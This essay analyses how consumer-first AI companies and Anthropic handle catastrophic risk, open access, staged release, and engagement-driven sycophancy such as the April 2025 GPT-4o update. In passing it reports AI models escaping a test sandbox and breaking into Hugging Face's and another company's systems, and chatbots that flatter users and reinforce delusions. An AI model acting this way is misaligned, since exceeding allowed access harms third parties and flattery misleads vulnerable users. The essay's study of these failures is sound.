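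Anthropic still had influence, because its policy gave companies and lawmakers a working example. Williams and Freund consider frameworks of this kind a foundation for the new laws. Anthropic had hoped from the start that such policies would either become industry standards or shape legislation. But a company with much smaller sales could have had the same influence, since it came from example and lobbying.

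The more demanding commitments have not spread in the same way. Anthropic originally promised to stop developing and deploying more capable models if it couldn't make them safe enough. In February 2026 it dropped that promise, arguing that if it stopped while others continued, less careful companies would take the lead. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the change, notes that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That is a fair defence of Anthropic, but it also implies that the race to the top has not extended to these commitments, since Anthropic would have had much less reason to abandon them if competitors had been copying them.

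Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the retreat as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing anything like the Risk Reports in exchange. They are more hopeful about a new clause in which Anthropic promises to make a serious effort to match any competitor whose safeguards are clearly more effective, if the cost is comparable.

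## The case for mass products and against warnings of catastrophe

The heads of consumer-first companies argue that putting advanced AI in many hands is safer than restricting access to it, that developers learn about harms by releasing products, and that frightening people leads to bad policy. They seldom claim that the technology is harmless. Some of their allies also argue that the suffering of people alive today should take priority over disasters that may never happen. A person can accept any one of these arguments and reject the others.

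### Access and the balance of power

Mark Zuckerberg has made the argument for wide access at the greatest length. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025), he promised everyone an AI that would help them pursue their own goals, and contrasted this with unnamed rivals who wanted to automate all valuable work. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), he argued that giving everyone superintelligence is also the safest option. In his view, people want conflicting things, so no single AI could be good to everyone, however well its makers trained it. Whoever directs the most capable AI would therefore gain power over people who want something else. He expects people and institutions with similar tools to hold each other in check, as they do in a democracy.

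His main example is a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person has such a lawyer, that person wins cases they deserve to lose, but if everyone has one, courts may become fairer because money buys less of an advantage. On this view, the most dangerous thing a developer can do is train a powerful model and keep it to itself, even for safety reasons.

Sam Altman holds a similar view. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, published in April, wrote that either a handful of companies will control superintelligence or people will hold it in a decentralised way, and that the second is much better. That same month he criticised Anthropic for showing Mythos to only a few dozen organisations. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) quotes him comparing this to threatening people with a bomb and then selling them a shelter for $100 million. In June,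 Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, likened AI to the electrification of rural America, where ordinary life changed as access spread. (Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist.)

Price is also part of the argument. Anthropic made television commercials in February 2026 that mocked advertising in chatbots, and Altman replied that the company "serves an expensive product to rich people", according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026). He has a point, since most ChatGPT users pay nothing.

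The most serious objection is that wide access also helps attackers. Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* (2026) gives Dario Amodei's example of an untrained person engineering a dangerous virus with a model's help. Zuckerberg's lawyer example fits this case poorly because each side in court can answer the other. Someone who spreads a virus needs to succeed only once, and defenders then need months to make and distribute a vaccine.

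A rough calculation shows how much the number of users matters. Suppose each user has a probability p of carrying out such an attack with the model's help, and that n users act independently. The chance of at least one attack is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is one in a billion, the chance is about 0.001% with 10,000 vetted users and about 70% with ChatGPT's 1.2 billion. Safeguards would have to reduce p to about one in 120 billion to bring the second figure down to 1%. The starting value of p is invented and may be far too high, but a company that serves the general public needs much stronger safeguards than one with a few vetted customers.

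Zuckerberg replies that defenders will have more computing power than attackers, and sometimes better models. On biological weapons, he would control physical materials and speed up the approval of new treatments. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused serious trouble. That record is somewhat reassuring about people who already have the skills, but Amodei worries about people who don't. Zuckerberg says he would change his strategy if harmful examples appeared, but that would help little if the first example were a pandemic.

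His case is better on cybersecurity, because engineers can copy a repair to every affected machine within days. He points out that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used freely available models to patch its systems after a break-in in summer 2026. He also proposes that developers give the government partly trained models, so officials can fix critical systems before the public gets access. This is sensible, but it implies that some people should have the technology before others.

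Most of the industry sided with wide access in July 2026, when OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft signed a letter in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic refused to sign. Bokhari (2026), in *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry's Black Sheep*, considers the refusal self-serving and quotes a popular jibe: "Guns are dangerous, so only I should be allowed to have them." Amodei says he does not want to ban open-weight models as a category, but he wants mandatory safety tests.

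Access to a free assistant also doesn't give people the power to decide how the company trains it, what it refuses to do or what it costs next year. Zuckerberg accepts that an AI able to improve itself could outmatch everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's computing power. He proposes that companies reserve most of their computing power for the public, so the balance of power would depend on their keeping that promise. Matt Lane of the digital-rights group Fight for the Future agrees with him about open models, but told Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's models. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* points out that the letter leaves out Meta's main source of revenue.

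In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI wrote that people around the world should decide democratically on the limits of AI systems, but admitted that it did not yet know how to arrange this. Altman repeated the aim in April 2026 without describing a mechanism. The access argument is therefore convincing about the benefits of AI but much less convincing about who would be in charge.

### Learning from release

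In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would use it to produce convincing falsehoods in bulk. It released progressively larger versions, and then the full model that November. Altman now calls the worry "misplaced", but says it led OpenAI to "iterative deployment", which means releasing successive models and learning from how people use each one.

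The argument for mass products is that nobody can foresee everything people will do with a model. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company does not expect to predict every problem from theory, so it has to test systems in the real world. For example, if a harmful reply occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a laboratory that tests 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it. A product that handles a million conversations a day will produce about ten such replies daily. The company can then find and fix the problem if someone is looking for it and users recognise the harm. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because the updated model flattered users too much.

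Altman's second reason is that society needs time to adapt. Schools, courts and software companies can adjust to a slightly better model each year more easily than to one enormous jump. Altman and Pachocki make a similar point about cars, which became broadly useful only once there were seat belts, traffic laws and driving licences.

Both reasons assume that the harm from each release is small enough to recover from. Learning from release does not work for a risk like a pandemic, because the lesson comes too late. It also works badly for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. The outcome of GPT-2's release does not show that worries about later models are misplaced, because GPT-2 could barely keep a story coherent for a page.

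A model can also do damage before its release. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a sandbox, a closed test environment, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Customers could not have warned OpenAI about this behaviour because they did not have the models. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that Altman described the escape as OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call.

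OpenAI replies that it never relied on release alone. Altman wrote in April that iterative deployment was not the company's only safety strategy, and that models also had to be safe in themselves. In September he went further, telling Fortune that OpenAI should not train or release a model without a credible safety case, meaning an evidence-backed argument that people can monitor and control it. This answers the objection, but by adding the kind of advance precaution that Anthropic recommends. Staged release remains a good way to find common, reversible harms, which include most consumer harm, but a developer has to know enough about rare, permanent harms before it releases anything.

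### Warnings as policy and as marketing

Zuckerberg says he is surprised that developers talk so much about doom, and that he does not understand why anyone who expected AI to make most people irrelevant would rush to build it. The related policy argument is that warnings frighten voters and politicians even though nobody has good evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. On this view, politicians then pass laws that slow down the companies they can regulate, while foreign competitors carry on. Zuckerberg considers even a two-month lead extremely valuable, and says that delaying American releases by a month could put the country's leadership in AI at risk. According to Vox, accelerationists, who want AI to advance quickly with little regulation, also argue that safety rules would protect large laboratories from start-ups.

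Critics of these warnings are right that the probabilities are weak evidence. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the odds of human extinction within a decade were over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, has estimated 10–20%, and Elon Musk as high as 20%. Nobody derived these figures from observed frequencies, because there are none. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, but she told Fortune (2026) only that the risk was "not zero" and that anything more precise would be a guess.

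Many people took Hubinger's post as either a communications blunder or an attempt to advertise Anthropic weeks before its share sale. Marketing may influence what a company repeats, but it can't explain why the belief is so common. Hinton, for example, holds it even though he left Google in 2023 and has no model to sell.

A bigger problem for the policy argument is that an unknown probability is not necessarily low. Governments can wait for evidence about harms they can later repair, but if they wait for proof of an irreversible harm, they lose the chance to prevent it. Evidence about some of the dangers has also improved. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #73*, the *New York Times* reported that the American government abandoned its hands-off policy in 2026 because Mythos could speed up complex cyberattacks. If so, the government changed its policy in response to a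 demonstrated ability, after years of warnings had failed to persuade it.

A sceptic could reasonably reply that evidence about hacking justifies rules on hacking but is only weak evidence about the risk of extinction. Altman made a similar point in September, telling Axios (2026) that he did not want people to project "all sorts of things" onto the Hugging Face break-in, although he thought the general pace of progress called for caution. But the break-in was a small case of AI systems doing something their makers did not intend, so it is some evidence about loss of control. The link from loss of control to human extinction is still mostly theoretical.

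Zuckerberg objects to other people's warnings of catastrophe but also makes his own. In his August essay, he warns of tyranny and of a single superintelligence that nobody can check, and he presents Meta's products as the remedy. As evidence, his warning has much the same weakness as theirs, since it concerns a machine that does not exist. *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, a critique of the essay, criticises him for using the word "superintelligence" more than fifty times without defining it.

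### Suffering now

Accelerationists also make the moral argument that every precaution that delays AI harms the people it could have helped. Vox notes, in its account of their views, that tens of millions of people have cancer, millions more have Alzheimer's disease, and 700 million live in poverty. Accelerationists are assuming that advanced AI would bring large medical and economic gains soon, that precautions would delay those gains, and that definite suffering should count for more than speculative disaster.

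The third assumption is the most doubtful, because a small chance of a very large loss can outweigh a smaller but certain loss. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, which is a generous estimate, a year's delay would result in six million deaths that AI could have prevented. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, so the delay would, on average, save more people than it left to die if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points.

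Accelerationists can answer that nobody can measure such a small change in probability, and that a method which lets a guess of 0.1% outweigh everything else will justify almost any delay. They can also say that delay reduces risk only if researchers use the time well and competitors don't catch up. The second reply is better because it shows what the two sides would need to find out. If a year of extra safety research would make a serious difference, the case for waiting is strong even for people who think catastrophe unlikely, but if it would make no difference, the sick would wait longer without anyone being safer.

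Another version of the argument is about harm that AI does now. Heidy Khlaaf argues that Anthropic neglects ordinary chatbot errors, and Bokhari suggests that the company should do more about job losses and data centres. A consumer-first company seems well placed to make this argument, since it can see such harms in its own product. Whether talk of catastrophe draws attention away from these harms is a separate, empirical question.

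In practice, the companies talk more about cures than about harms to present users. Altman's principles include a promise to minimise "local harms" as well as catastrophic ones, but give little detail. Zuckerberg's essay covers jobs, data centres, hackers, biological weapons, tyranny and loss of control, and in it he promises a private mode that even Meta cannot read. It doesn't cover dependence, delusion or self-harm, although he proposes to give billions of people an agent that works on their relationships and health around the clock. The argument that present users come first would be stronger if the companies that benefit from it applied it to their own products.

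### Rejecting the risk, or leaving it out

Some prominent people dismiss catastrophic risk. Vox reports that accelerationists regard scenarios of AI turning on humanity as science fiction. It counts the investor Marc Andreessen among them and says Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has expressed broadly similar views. But neither runs a frontier developer, and the people who do mostly acknowledge the risk but leave it out of their advertising.

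OpenAI is the clearest example. Joshua Achiam, a long-standing researcher there, has written that existential risk is "real, even if unlikely", according to *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis*. Altman signed the 2023 extinction statement, and in their June 2026 plan he and Pachocki called for an international body that could slow down development when necessary. But the plan leads with the arrival of electricity and everyday uses such as understanding a medical bill, and mentions catastrophic risk by name only once. This emphasis isn't necessarily dishonest. Airlines don't advertise crash statistics, and a person who asks ChatGPT for a recipe can't do anything about pandemics. A company that never thinks about the risk would look the same to its customers, though, so they can't tell from the product message alone whether a company takes the risk into account.

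Mustafa Suleyman, who led Microsoft's consumer AI work at the time, took a middle position in November 2025 when he announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence", meaning advanced AI that would serve people. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risks* describes his plan as combining new capabilities with safety guardrails. The term implies that other kinds of superintelligence might not serve people, but it is mild enough to use in product marketing.

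Zuckerberg accepts that people could lose control of AI, and disagrees with Anthropic mainly about the remedy. After years of promoting open models, he wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that in August 2026 he said Meta would resume releasing some open models, and published one called Muse Glimmer the same day. The practical change is smaller than it looks, because he had never promised to release everything or nothing. His reasoning changed more, from treating openness as a possible source of danger to treating it as a protection. Days before the announcement, Meta had been dealing with one of its own models that had hacked another company. He also gave Meta's independent directors the power to approve safety criteria for new models, though he acknowledges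 that Meta is a founder-controlled company.

Musk has changed his tone repeatedly. Years ago he warned that with AI "we are summoning the demon", a remark that Afifi-Sabet (2026) revisits in *'With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'*. By July 2026 he was telling an interviewer to "enjoy the ride". He recorded the interview a day before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, according to The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026). Fortune reports that he then proposed that rival developers review each other's models before release, with government as a last resort. In September he called the danger "very significant" and said people should believe the Anthropic and OpenAI staff who were warning about it. In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, Legum (2026) is sceptical of this sudden agreement among executives and considers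 Amodei's proposed remedies fairly toothless.

Altman's change matters most because his company reaches the most people. In April 2026 he mocked fear-based marketing. By early September he was telling Axios that progress on safety would probably determine OpenAI's pace from then on, and he called the company "pragmatic centrists" who avoided both blind optimism and doomerism. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that later that month he backed the "pacing" of AI development and accepted that it would have a downside. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They wrote that they would rather never build it than give up human control.

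The break-in at Hugging Face probably explains much of this, since Altman has said it affected him strongly. His April principles had also left him room to change, because they allowed for periods when OpenAI would give people less power in exchange for more safety. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* describes the principles partly as a defence of OpenAI's business decisions, and a principle of adaptability can be used to justify a wide range of decisions.

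OpenAI has taken some action to back up its new language. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that an agent escaped from a training sandbox and that OpenAI, by its own account, responded in September by halting both training and tests of its strongest models, which hurt it competitively. But she notes that the November proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen if one did not. Altman and Brockman chose to write about controlling superintelligence on ChatGPT's fourth anniversary. OpenAI's positioning is therefore mixed again, as it was in 2023, since its chief executive warns about the technology while its product contains hardly any mention of the danger.

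## How usage figures decide which harms a consumer product addresses

A company with hundreds of millions of users can't read all their conversations, so it judges its product largely by engagement, meaning how often and how long people use it. Engagement figures quickly reveal problems that drive people away, but little about harms that leave usage unchanged. A harm that brings people back can even look like an improvement. The best-documented example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them regardless of the truth or their interests.

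### How a company chooses a version

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company was updating ChatGPT that spring. Engineers gave a model prompts, scored its replies, and adjusted the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The scores (reward signals) reflected whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked it. Engineers then ran standard tests of skills such as maths and coding, and experienced staff chatted with the model to judge how it felt to use. Finally, the company ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version while the rest kept the old one. It compared the two groups' ratings, their choices between replies shown side by side, and their patterns of use.

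Users' approval therefore influenced the product twice, in training and when managers chose what to release. If an update makes a chatbot slow, people use it less and the company drops the update. If an update makes advice about medicines slightly worse, most users can't tell, and usage barely changes. But if an update makes the chatbot tell lonely people that it understands them better than their families do, they may rate it highly and come back more often, so the company keeps the update. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, whenever nobody measures the harm separately or the people who measure it can't stop the release.

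OpenAI had safety tests that could stop a release. They mostly covered malicious users and, for the most capable models, risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The company also tested answers to questions about suicide and health, but it had no release test for flattery. Its checks against catastrophic misuse were therefore much stronger than its checks against harm to ordinary people who enjoyed the product.

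### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was the default model for most ChatGPT users. For the April update, engineers added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. They also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and recent information. OpenAI says each change looked beneficial separately, but together they probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

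A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.5, while users' ratings score them at 0.4 and 0.9. If users' ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the total scores are

honest: 0.8 − 0.4w
flattering: 0.5 + 0.4w.

The honest reply scores higher as long as the weight w is below 0.375, so training would favour honesty at 0.3 and flattery at 0.4. A fairly small change in w can reverse the result, and engineers who test several small changes one at a time may not anticipate the reversal.

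OpenAI admitted that some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off before it released the GPT‑4o update. Its A/B tests were positive, and it went ahead because the users who tried the update liked it, a decision it called "the wrong call". In its shorter first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. They report that daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure for the company by April 2025. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told them that tracking usage was controversial when he introduced it in early 2023 because researchers didn't see why it mattered. Four employees said that one candidate version,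 known internally as HH, stood out in A/B tests because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back the next day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the *Times* that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. If the employees are right about the timing, the company was more aware of the problem than it later implied. The claim about return visits also depends on anonymous staff, though OpenAI lists usage patterns among its A/B test measures. Both accounts agree on the main point, that favourable user data outweighed the testers' doubts.

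OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT praised them too much. It gave one user an encouraging answer about a café for soggy cereal. On Sunday night the company changed the instructions included in every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

That version, GG, was also sycophantic. OpenAI described it as more balanced, but Sam Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too flattering, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose the version's gains in maths, science and coding. The public complaints therefore led OpenAI to remove the flattery that people found ridiculous, but a milder kind remained until August. In May a Canadian user, Allan Brooks, spent weeks believing ChatGPT's assurances that the world's fate depended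 on discoveries he had made. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed more than a million words of the conversation and found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in it.

HH was an extreme result of a method that OpenAI used routinely. ziyunli's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that GPT-4o owed much of its popularity to training on users' choices between pairs of replies. ChatGPT was showing users these pairs millions of times a day. Early versions that relied heavily on the choices scored hardly any better on the company's science and reasoning tests. Some staff warned that overusing such data could make the model unsafe, but its success with users encouraged engineers to continue.

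### Small percentages of a very large number

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated the percentage of users who showed signs of serious distress in a given week. Platformer multiplied the percentages by the 800 million people who then used ChatGPT weekly. The last column of the table applies the same percentages to today's 1.2 billion. These figures are only illustrative, because both the model and its users have changed since then.

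| Sign in a week's conversations | Share of users | At 800 million users | At 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

Some people show more than one of these signs, so adding the rows would count them more than once. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* gives a figure of about three million people a week, roughly the total of the October rows if nobody appears in more than one.

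These figures don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's condition. About one American adult in twenty seriously considers suicide in a given year, so any product with a billion users will have many suicidal people among them. Distressed people also seek out chatbots. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study in which almost half of the severely distressed adults who used generative AI turned to it for help. Nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 asked a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a briefing from the GAO, the American government's audit office. A product can therefore have a high proportion of suicidal users without making people suicidal, as a crisis line does.

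Detection errors add more uncertainty. If 500 in every million users show signs of psychosis, a detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else would flag 450 people correctly and about 500 incorrectly. OpenAI itself warns of this problem. The count can also be too low, since people may hide their symptoms. Mental health professionals told the *Times* that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because perhaps 5% to 15% of the population is prone to delusional thinking.

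Studies of individual users give somewhat better evidence of harm. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. But participants chose how long to spend on it, and lonely people may have chatted more. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, describes an analysis in which chatbots often reinforced delusional users' beliefs. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reports that at one large medical centre, 61% of the cases doctors linked to chatbots involved a first episode of psychosis. Those patients might have become ill anyway. There is good evidence that chatbots have reinforced delusions, but much weaker evidence about how many people would have stayed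 well without them.

OpenAI could learn more than outside researchers can, because an A/B test is a randomised experiment. If users with one version show more signs of psychosis than users with another, the version is probably responsible. The difficulty is that rare harms require enormous tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% level of significance, each group needs about

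n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

users. If a new version raises the share of people who return the next day from 50% to 51%, about 39,000 users per group are enough to detect it. If the same version raises signs of psychosis by a tenth, from 0.07% to 0.077%, the test needs about 2.4 million per group. A test with 100,000 users in each would find the gain in engagement and very probably miss the harm, which at 800 million users would be another 56,000 people a week.

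### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results looked good. This was the right fix, because a company can test a model on thousands of deliberately difficult conversations without waiting for rare ones to occur. In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating, and it updated GPT-5 that October with advice from more than 170 clinicians. It also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to the standard tests for later models.

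OpenAI estimated that the October update reduced undesirable replies by 65% to 80% in actual use, depending on the type of conversation. Clinicians who compared more than 1,800 replies found that the updated model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones than GPT-4o. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time and OpenAI wrote the definitions of a good reply. A psychiatrist at Stanford University whose laboratory tested GPT-5 with Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, told the *Times* that it was better at detecting mental health problems but couldn't recognise harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken as conversations got longer.

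All of these measure what the chatbot writes, not how many fewer people became ill. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that a later product for teenagers still did badly in Common Sense Media's tests.

The effect on usage is even harder to establish. In October 2025 Turley told staff that the company was under more competitive pressure than ever and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. He declared a "Code Orange", and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Altman had already said that ChatGPT could be friendlier again because OpenAI had dealt with the serious mental health problems. On 1 December Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation, according to the Associated Press (2025). Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic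 Sweats*, says the memo called for "better use of user signals" and first place on LM Arena, a ranking in which people choose between replies from different models. Tangermann infers that OpenAI was willing to accept more sycophancy. Whether or not that is right, the company was returning to the kind of data that had misled it in April.

ChatGPT still kept growing, and now has 50% more users than it had that October. It might have grown faster with a more flattering model, but the safer one clearly didn't ruin the business. OpenAI also retired GPT-4o in February 2026, despite protests from people who felt attached to it. Fortune (2026) reports that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, so the company lost little by retiring it.

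Some safety measures hardly affect usage because most people never encounter them. OpenAI later gave ChatGPT short summaries of earlier warning signs, to help it recognise a risk of self-harm or violence that develops over time. In internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with the summaries and those without. By contrast, everybody notices when the chatbot becomes less warm, and reminders to take a break are meant to reduce use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's safety researchers got the idea for such reminders from the MIT study but weren't sure how hard to press the product team. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and the company took up the idea only months later, after reports of serious harm.

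### What advertising adds

ChatGPT had no advertisements when OpenAI released HH, so sycophancy doesn't depend on advertising. OpenAI had other reasons to want more users, including subscription sales and investors' expectations. Advertising adds revenue for each extra conversation. If a free user's message costs c to answer and brings in advertising revenue of a, it changes profit by a − c. Without advertisements the change is −c, as it is for a message from a subscriber who has already paid a flat fee.

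OpenAI anticipated the objection in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). The company promised in January that advertisements would not influence answers and that it would keep conversations private from advertisers. Advertisements would appear only on the free tier and the cheapest subscription, and would not be shown to users OpenAI believed to be under 18 or in conversations about health, mental health or politics. It also wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." That promise does not cover the number of people who come back each day, which was the subject of the October target. A spokesperson had told the *Times* that OpenAI paid attention to return visits because they showed that ChatGPT was useful. Return visits often do show this, but HH also had a good return rate.

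Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned over the advertisements, argued that they would give OpenAI strong incentives to override its own rules, Gizmodo reports. According to *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path*, she also pointed to press reports that the company already optimised for daily users, probably by making the model more flattering. That second point isn't independent evidence, but her prediction about the rules has some support. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, found that OpenAI had changed its advertising rules four times between March and August and had started accepting some health advertisements, though this is a much smaller change than making the chatbot more flattering.

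OpenAI's advertising revenue has grown quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put it at an annual rate of $1 billion in August. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the rate rose from $2 billion before the holiday season to $3 billion by early December. The $2 billion figure is a safer guide, because the later one follows Cyber Monday, an unusually busy day for online shopping. Two billion dollars is about 5% of OpenAI's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace, and less than $2 a year for each weekly user. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August.

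Advertising therefore probably strengthens the incentive, though not by much yet. It may also steer the company towards different conversations, since an advertiser will pay more to reach someone planning a holiday than someone who has talked all night about a simulated universe. But *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) observes that AI companies have mostly adapted the older internet's system of charging for views and clicks. Under that system, more visits usually mean more revenue.

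### Meta's rules for minors

Meta already earned nearly all its money from advertising when it put chatbots into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters published parts of an internal document of more than 200 pages that set out what those chatbots were allowed to do. They were allowed to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called those passages erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked.

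Poor measurement largely explains OpenAI's failure in April, but not Meta's. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. They had seen the examples, so another test would hardly have helped. Reuters also reported, citing two people familiar with the discussions, that Mark Zuckerberg had criticised managers for releasing digital companions too cautiously and had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. If that is accurate, the wish for an engaging product influenced the rules before any user data came in, though it may not be why the staff approved the passage about children.

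Within weeks of the rules becoming public, Meta said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers, as well as discussions of self-harm and eating disorders. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters. Reporters and senators had put pressure on the company to address the harm, which usage figures had not done.

### Subscriptions and business customers

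A company that charges for its chatbot does not need advertisers, but it still benefits from making the chatbot likeable, because people renew what they enjoy. The company earns as much from a subscriber who pays because the chatbot praises their novel as from one who pays because it corrects the grammar.

Sycophancy also starts in training, before anyone pays for the product. Developers commonly train models on people's judgments of which replies are better, and people like to be told they are right. Anthropic researchers studied this in 2023 using 266 common misconceptions. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), they found that the systems developers train to predict human preferences often favoured a convincingly written reply that agreed with the user's mistake over an accurate one. Any company that trains on human approval can have this problem, including one that sells only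 to businesses.

Business customers have some protection where mistakes show quickly, as in code. They have less with a strategy paper or a manager's pet project, where a mistake may take years to show and the person judging the assistant is the one it praises. Employers may also consider staff usage figures when they decide whether to renew a tool.

Some of an AI developer's business customers serve vulnerable consumers. In 2020 OpenAI was selling access to its language model to Replika, an app for creating AI companions, and many Replika users fell in love with their companions. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested OpenAI's model and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed answers about eating disorders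 and suicide. Some of her colleagues argued that adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika stopped working together a year before ChatGPT launched. Krueger told the *Times* that some of the later harm to users had been foreseen.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had a test for sycophancy in 2022, about three years before OpenAI, the leading consumer company, made one part of its release process. Anthropic had no product on sale then and so no usage figures to protect. Its test for this consumer harm came from research into losing control of AI. AI safety researchers were already worried about models that pursue human approval at the expense of everything else, partly because such a model might hide its mistakes from the people supervising it.

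## Which risks the companies' written safety policies cover

The frontier safety frameworks of the largest American developers set limits for weapons and, in most cases, for hacking and loss of control, but none for harm to users' mental health or to children. This is true of both Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks, so a company's positioning is a poor guide to which risks its framework covers. OpenAI's release tests had a similar gap in April 2025, when it released its flattering GPT-4o update with tests for help with biological weapons but none for sycophancy.

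### From a danger to a safeguard

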